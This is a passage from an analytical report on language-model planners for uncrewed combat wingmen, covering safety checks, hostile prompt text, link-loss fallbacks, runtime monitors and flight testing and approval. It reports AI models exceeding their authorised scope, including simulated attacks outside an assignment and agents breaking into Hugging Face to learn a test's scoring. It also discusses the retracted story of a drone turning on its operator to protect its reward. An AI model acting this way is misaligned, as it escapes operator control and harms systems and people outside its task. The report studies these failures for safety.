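It would be better to add a check that works differently from the model. Ordinary code could prompt the pilot whenever the model chooses a launch but the order contains no word for an attack. Even this check would not be fully independent, because the same engineers may have overlooked the same case in the code and in the prompt. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to Ganssle's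 account of the experiment, 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same requirements, and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. The results ruled out independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

### False information and hostile text

A language model can invent a fact and then plan around it. When Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures, they found 430 cases in which it made up a target that wasn't in the picture and another 702 in which it treated a doubtful object as confirmed by the picture. The Beihang model doesn't name targets, but a planner that does needs a check that each one is in the current list of radar contacts. That check is easy to write, but it can't establish that a contact identified as a fighter really is one.

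False sensor data are harder to deal with, because the model receives only what the software puts in the prompt. If the radar reports an aircraft that isn't there, the prompt will describe it just as it would a real one. Comparing the report with another sensor or another aircraft's radar would help, provided that the two reports don't come from the same source. Two wingmen that share data may both display a false contact that only one of them detected.

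Simple code can lose information too. The Beihang executor detects a new target when the number of radar contacts goes up. If one contact fades just as another appears, the total stays the same, so the executor misses the new target and continues the search. Giving each contact its own number and comparing the lists would fix this.

Hostile text is a danger specific to language models. A model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it can mistake data for an order. Yeke and colleagues cite several studies in which hostile prompts led robots with language-model planners to take unsafe actions. A wingman would be most exposed if its model read radio transcripts, messages from other units or documents. The safest arrangement is to give the model only authenticated orders from its own pilot and sensor data as numbers in fixed fields. A restricted list of tasks also limits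 what a successful attack could make the aircraft do.

### When the link is lost

Shi and colleagues assume a data link that works perfectly as long as the aircraft are within 200 km of each other, but their own tactics could take the aircraft out of that range. After the fighter turns away, the wingmen keep flying towards the enemy to guide the fighter's missiles. Flying in opposite directions at Mach 0.85, they separate by about 524 metres a second. If they were 15 to 45 km apart when the fighter turned, as they were at the start of the experiment, they would be out of range in five to six minutes.

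In the published task list, a wingman that lost its link during a search would fly straight ahead until it found a new target, with no limit on time, distance or fuel. It would then move on to a missile launch by default and request the pilot's permission. The authorisation step would stop it from firing unless the pilot had given permission before the link failed, but the list has no step that would make it turn back.

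Formation flying requires the fighter's position, which normally arrives over the link, so it may be a less safe fallback than it sounds. Losing the link could also disable collision avoidance, which is supposed to work without the pilot. The wingman's radar covers only 60 degrees to either side of its nose, so without the link the wingman would have no obvious way to locate a friendly aircraft behind it.

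A useful fallback has to work with what the wingman still has on board.

| Fallback behaviour | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the current task | Navigation | The order may no longer be right |
| Circle at an agreed point | Navigation and a fuel estimate | The point may no longer be safe |
| Fly home by an agreed route | Navigation, fuel and clear airspace | Friendly forces may not recognise a silent aircraft |
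| Rejoin the fighter | The fighter's position | The position is out of date or missing |

Ordinary code could run these actions in sequence on a timer. A wingman might spend 30 seconds finishing a search leg, circle for five minutes, and then fly home while it still has enough fuel. It should break off an attack at once unless the pilot has already approved it.

Another good reason not to let a language model improvise here is that the pilot cannot ask a silent wingman what it is doing, so he has to predict it. If he knows the sequence it will follow, he can keep clear of the meeting point and tell others which way the aircraft will return.

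### The drone that never attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, described a rogue drone at a conference in London. The conference report quoted by Willison (2023) presented the incident as a simulated test. The drone's mission was to destroy air-defence missile sites, and a human had the final say on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated the human's refusals as an obstacle and attacked him.

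No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the correction by the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added. TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* kept its headline but added the correction.

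The story illustrates a badly specified goal, though it is not evidence of how any drone behaves. Suppose a training program gives an agent ten points for each site it destroys and none for obeying the operator when he refuses permission to attack. Any behaviour that prevents refusals then raises the score. Subtracting points for harming the operator would remove one such behaviour but leave others, such as ignoring his messages. A better scoring rule would give as many points for obeying a refusal as for a successful attack. It would be safer still to have separate code, which the agent cannot influence, control access to the weapon.

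This problem mainly concerns combat agents that learn their behaviour from a score. But developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and in 2026 some of those models went well beyond their instructions.

### Models that exceed their authorised scope

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The British government's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, without being asked to, the model attacked simulated computer systems outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The testers had switched off some of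 its safeguards, so the public version may do this less often.

An incident involving real systems occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the break-in seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. This resembles the 2023 story in that the agents had shifted from doing the task to pursuing the score.

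Little of this applies directly to a planner like the Beihang one. The models in these tests could write and run programs, use networks and work for long periods. A model that picks one number from eight can do nothing else, however capable it is. Its designers can still make the aircraft exceed an order. In the Beihang library, for example, a wingman told only to search moves on to preparing a launch.

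The evidence is more relevant to planners such as Scout AI's Fury, which writes commands for several vehicles and changes the plan during the mission. It is also uncertain whether a larger model makes such a planner safer. A larger model may misunderstand fewer orders, but GPT-6 Astra went outside its assigned scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

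### What ordinary code can stop

Even a task from a fixed list can be dangerous in the wrong situation. For example, flying in formation can cause a collision if another aircraft is in the way. The wingman therefore also needs a deterministic safety layer, which is ordinary code that gives the same output for the same input and checks the model's choice before the aircraft acts on it.

A master's student at the University of Texas at Arlington tested a language model as the planner for a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The model chose one manoeuvre at a time from a small library and specified where the obstacles were. Conventional software called a model predictive controller then calculated a short path around them, flew the first part and recalculated. With the controller switched off, the drone touched an obstacle even though the model had specified its position correctly.

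The experiment's controller also had weaknesses that a wingman's designers should not repeat. It relied on the model for information about obstacles, so it presumably could not avoid one that the model had missed. It also treated avoidance as a strong preference that it could trade against other aims, rather than as an absolute limit. A wingman's safety layer should get the positions of other aircraft directly from its sensors and data link. Otherwise a single model error could both produce a bad plan and prevent the safety layer from catching it.

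A runtime monitor is simpler than such a controller, because it doesn't have to find a good path. It watches for a limit that is about to be broken and hands control to a safe backup manoeuvre. The difficulty is to intervene early enough. The radius r of a level turn depends on the speed v, the load factor n and the acceleration of gravity g:

r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

At Mach 0.85 and a load factor of 3, the turn radius is about 2.5 km. A wingman heading straight for a forbidden zone must start to turn at least that far from the boundary, and every second of delay adds 262 metres to that distance. A monitor that triggers only when the aircraft reaches the boundary is too late to prevent the violation.

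Monitors can enforce a minimum height, the edge of an area, the fuel needed to get home, or the rule that a launch requires a valid permission for that target. The aircraft can measure or store the quantities these limits depend on. No simple program can enforce "attack only what the pilot meant", because it would have to compare a target with an intention. Monitors can also conflict. A minimum height might prevent the wingman from avoiding a collision, so engineers have to decide beforehand which limit has priority.

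### What general knowledge could add

All these guards depend on someone having foreseen the danger. A language model's general knowledge might help it recognise a danger that nobody foresaw.

Some experimental support for this comes from robotics. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) studied scenes whose parts are familiar but whose combination is misleading, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights, which a self-driving car may mistake for working signals. They used a language model to monitor two kinds of controller in simulation, a rule-based program for driving and a learned one for handling objects. The model identified many of the misleading scenes, and its judgments largely agreed with human reasoning. An airliner flying near two fighters is a comparable case, because each aircraft is ordinary on its own but the combination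 could cause a mistake.

Some of the same researchers addressed the delay in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). A small, fast model checks whether an observation looks unusual. If it does, a slower model chooses among fallback plans that engineers have prepared, while a conventional controller keeps all of those plans possible until the slower model answers. They tested the method with quadrotors and autonomous vehicles. This method would suit a wingman better than letting a model plan freely, because the pilot could learn the short list of fallbacks in advance.

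These experiments support using a language model as an alarm more than as a planner. They included no opponent trying to create misleading scenes and did not compare a language model with a learned agent in air combat. False alarms would also matter, because a wingman that withdraws whenever something looks odd leaves its pilot alone. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Adaptive and Secure UAV Control*, a dissertation on drone security, also claims that language models can spot unfamiliar anomalies, but warns that the small computers on drones severely limit the use of such models.

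General knowledge can also help a model find a way around a warning. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, GPT-5.4 models that reasoned longer declined fewer of the instructions they should have. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning helped the models make plans that looked workable for impossible tasks. A wingman could use the same knowledge more safely if its model could raise an alarm but not cancel one.

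## How such an aircraft could be tested and approved

The US Air Force and its partners have tested combat agents trained by machine learning since 2020, first in simulators and then in modified F-16s. Their methods are the best available starting point for testing a language-model planner, but their results are weak evidence of how such a planner would perform.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

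In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, had beaten a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course by the same score.

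DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials took place in a simulator, so they needed no safety pilot. They also gave the agents an advantage that no pilot has. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains that each agent received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft without sensor error. An agent scored by pointing its nose at the opponent from close range and did not have to fire a gun. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the event's co-host, an Air Force weapons school graduate, considered this very different from real F-16 training. The trials showed that an agent with perfect information can outfly a very good pilot in a simulator.

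Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot was on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions "some differences" from the simulations but does not describe them. In September 2023 an agent flew against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these dogfights.

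The X-62A tests had many safeguards. The Air Current describes a system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said this made every test no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The teams also had rules for stopping a fight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists a minimum height of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

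Shield AI is also more open than DARPA about how flight differed from simulation. Pilots found that its agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, so engineers retrained it with a limit on closing speed. The company reports that later flights were safer and more precise.

The Pentagon did not disclose who won the 2023 dogfights, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). It acknowledged that the tests came "in advance of formal verification methods", which prove mathematically that software obeys its rules. The flights therefore showed that a learned agent can fly a close fight safely inside a strong protective system, but not that it would be safe without one.

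### Have Remy and a real sensor

In 2025, students at the test pilot school worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project in which agents flew the X-62A to avoid simulated missiles. The engineers varied the simulated conditions at random during training, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range. Aerospace America reports that the team chose at least five agents from dozens for about six flights that autumn. The crew took off, chose an agent on a tablet and took back control when the missile had hit or missed or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit.

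The agents mostly behaved as they had in simulation, but sometimes they manoeuvred in ways that the fighter pilots did not recognise. Participants said the aim was to find out whether skills learned in simulation would transfer to flight, and all agreed that the skills had transferred. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points (individual planned trials) but no success rate.

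In a later X-62A campaign, the agent used data from a real sensor instead of perfect information. An infrared pod tracked a live T-38 jet and passed the data to the agent, which flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company does not state how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to get away. A wingman would need constraints that keep its agent within limits set by the operator as much as it would need a good agent. A parallel campaign evaluated such constraints, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

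### VENOM and what AIR means to measure

The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, but in July 2026 an agent flew a standard F-16 fitted with the VENOM kit. The pilot took off, gave the agent control and took control back for the landing. DARPA (2026) reports that he could change between human and AI control with a switch, and that the kit left the jet's core software unchanged. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (DVIDS, 2026) reports that the team had spent months on ground tests, including airworthiness checks, and had flown the modified aircraft without an agent in June. DARPA has not published a comparison between the flight and the simulations. The flight shows that the kit works, but it does not show how well the agent can fight.

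DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme will use the VENOM aircraft to test air combat agents. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, told Aerospace America that the agents will have the same sensors and the same gaps in their knowledge as human pilots. They will start with dogfights, move to longer distances, and then fly two against two and four against four. Some tests will include electronic warfare. AIR therefore addresses several omissions that *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in the X-62A programme, including contested conditions and uncooperative opponents.

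Valpiani wants to measure how well agents cope with "uncertainty, deception and degradation". DARPA also wants its models to predict more accurately what an agent will do in flight. DARPA has published the order of the tests but no pass marks, such as how often an agent may break a safety rule. The stage that begins with two against two is the most relevant to a wingman, because each agent then has to communicate with a partner and keep out of its way.

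### Why the results do not transfer to a language-model planner

Engineers know the physical range of every numerical input to a learned combat agent and can vary each one in simulation, as the Have Remy team did. A pilot's order has no such range, so even after collecting thousands of wordings of "patrol that area", testers cannot know how much of what pilots will say under stress they have covered.

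A language model's answers are also harder to predict. A small change in an opponent's position usually calls for a small change in steering, although a learned agent can also react abruptly. Changing one word of an order can reverse its meaning, and a language model may respond differently even to a rewording that leaves the meaning the same. A test with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to another.

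Updates cause a further problem. A new model may misread orders that the old one understood, even if it is better on average. A change to the prompt or the behaviour library can have the same effect. An air force can reduce this problem by storing one version on board and refusing automatic updates, but the variety of orders would still be a problem.

The X-62A's protections would also miss the most likely errors. Its 200 limits concern the safe operation of the jet, so a wingman could search the wrong area at a safe height and speed without breaking any of them. An uncrewed wingman also has no safety pilot to take over. In July 2023, the Air Force flew a learned agent without a safety pilot for three hours on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* credits a "multi-layer safety framework". For a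 language-model planner, one of those layers would have to check whether the planner's task matched the pilot's order.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a planner fails with probability p each time it receives an order. The chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

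(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim a rate below 1 per cent, and after 3,000, a rate below 0.1 per cent. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent is not very reassuring. If 150 wingmen each received 20 orders a day, about three of those 3,000 orders would go wrong. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, such as a patrol in the wrong direction, so attack orders need a separate count and a much stricter limit.

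There have been far too few flight tests to support such claims. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a runtime monitor for the X-62A that passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, while a human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. This is a good result for a new system, but with 14 trials and no failures, the exact 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 19 per cent. If the 27 infrared intercepts were all the attempts and all succeeded, the bound for them would be about 11 per cent.

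Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for an hour in May 2024. According to *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024), he said he had seen enough to trust the AI with the decision to launch weapons, though he promised that there would always be human oversight. Even if the AI had flown 20 engagements without a failure in that hour, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 14 per cent.

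The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same, and both conditions are hard to meet. The Beihang model nearly always repeats its answer to the same question, so asking it 300 times is little better than asking once. Thirty wordings repeated ten times each may count as only 30 independent trials, which gives a bound of about 10 per cent. In the 2022–23 X-62A programme, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights, though very informative, were not 21 trials of one system.

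Finally, the bound applies only to situations like those tested. Three thousand runs without a failure in good weather with a perfect data link do not limit how high the failure rate could be at night under jamming.

### What a convincing test would contain

The planner's rare misreadings and the pilot's ability to catch them need separate tests. The test for misreadings could run automatically. Pilots would first record orders while flying a simulator, and people who had not built the planner would decide which task each order meant. Some orders would match no task, and the planner should respond to those with a question. The planner would then answer thousands of these orders once each, and the testers would count dangerous errors separately from harmless ones.

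In the second part, fighter pilots would lead two wingmen while flying their own jet from a simulated cockpit. Selmonaj and colleagues built a link that lets people fly with or against learned combat agents in VR-Forces, the simulator that RTDynamics also uses. They report no trial with pilots, but the link could serve as a basis for such a trial.

The simulation must never pause, and the model should run on the computer the wingman would carry. The data link should slow down, lose messages or fail completely at times the pilot does not know in advance. The testers should also invent events that the planner's developers have not seen. For example, an unidentified aircraft might join two enemy fighters, or a wingman might report that it is searching while it flies the wrong way. Some requests for permission to fire should be plausible but wrong, to test whether the pilot checks them.

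Each pilot should fly similar missions with the language model and with a fixed menu, and half the pilots should start with each. The executor, wingmen and opponents should be the same for both. Otherwise a better aircraft could explain a victory, as in the Beihang simulation. The comparison should also include the time the pilot takes to give the order, because a menu may respond faster than the model but take the pilot longer to use.

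The number of test runs needed depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. Suppose that pilots using the menu end up with the wrong task 3 per cent of the time and the language model reduces this to 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the testers would need about 760 orders with each system. Sixteen pilots could provide these if each gave 48 orders with the menu and 48 with the language model. Errors by the same pilot are likely to be related, so the testers would need more orders than this.

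The testers should set the pass marks before they start. Shield AI did this for its dogfighting agent, which had to win more than 90 per cent of its offensive fights and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. For a planner, the testers should also set safety limits on the number of attacks on the wrong target, wrong requests that pilots approve, and times the wingman fails to follow its fallback behaviour after losing the link. A planner that exceeds any of these limits should fail, even if its win rate is high.

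If the planner passed, a VENOM F-16 could act as the wingman in flight, with a pilot on board ready to take over. Another pilot would give it orders from a second fighter. This would test the planner under the radio conditions, noise and workload of real flight before anyone relied on it in an uncrewed aircraft.

### What the authorities ask for

The US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular aircraft configuration to take off, fly and land safely within approved limits, so an aircraft can be airworthy and still attack the wrong target. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, calls for more thorough analysis and testing of software the more control it has and the worse the accident it could cause.

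Civil authorities use test flights but also examine how engineers developed the software, because flight testing alone would take too long. Their usual target for a failure that would destroy an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Under the civil standard DO-178C, engineers trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. Nobody can trace the billions of parameters in a language model this way, but engineers could apply such a standard to the ordinary code around the model, including the check that blocks a launch without permission.

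In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance for civil AI systems that assist people or work with them. The guidance focuses on models trained by supervised and unsupervised learning. The agency expects developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the data cover them. This is feasible for a model that recognises runways but much harder for a general-purpose language model, because its developer can hardly list the text it was trained on. No civil or military authority appears to have published criteria for approving such a model as the planner of a combat aircraft.

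Weapons review is a separate legal process. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules instead, and Directive 3000.09 also calls for realistic testing and retesting after changes. The missile on a wingman will usually have passed its review long ago, but reviewers still face the hard question of whether the planner changes how that missile finds its target.

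An update to the model could change the outcome of a legal review. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews includes existing weapons after a modification that alters their function. An update that let the model choose among several contacts clearly should qualify, unlike a correction to its spelling. An air force could define beforehand which changes need a new review, so that the supplier does not decide this alone.

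### The case for flying early and updating fast

Some test pilots and engineers argue that long approval makes aircraft less safe. Gray told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until you fly, and that taking longer to find that out delays useful systems. A slow process can also leave a known fault in service while the correction awaits approval, and an opponent will not wait until it is fixed.

The X-62A supports this view. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes engineers changing the software on board in minutes, and in Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's engineers developed and tested corrections within hours. Because pilots flew with its agent, Shield AI discovered that the agent was too aggressive. More months in the same simulator might not have revealed the problem.

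But fast updates were safe on the X-62A because the weapons were simulated, and because a safety pilot and 200 limits helped prevent a bad update from causing a crash. A fleet of wingmen with real missiles would lack some of these protections, and one faulty update could affect every aircraft at once. The argument therefore supports early test flights much more strongly than fast changes to armed aircraft.

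Retesting a planner like the Beihang one can also be quick. A small onboard computer that takes 0.6 seconds to produce the planner's two answers to each order could work through 3,000 recorded orders in half an hour. An air force could run these orders after every update, try the new version on a few unarmed aircraft, and keep the old one ready to reinstall. It would also need to keep adding new orders, because a planner whose developers have corrected it on the same 3,000 will pass them but may still get a new one wrong. Updates that affect how an order can lead to an attack should still wait for tests with pilots and, if the function changes, a new weapons review.
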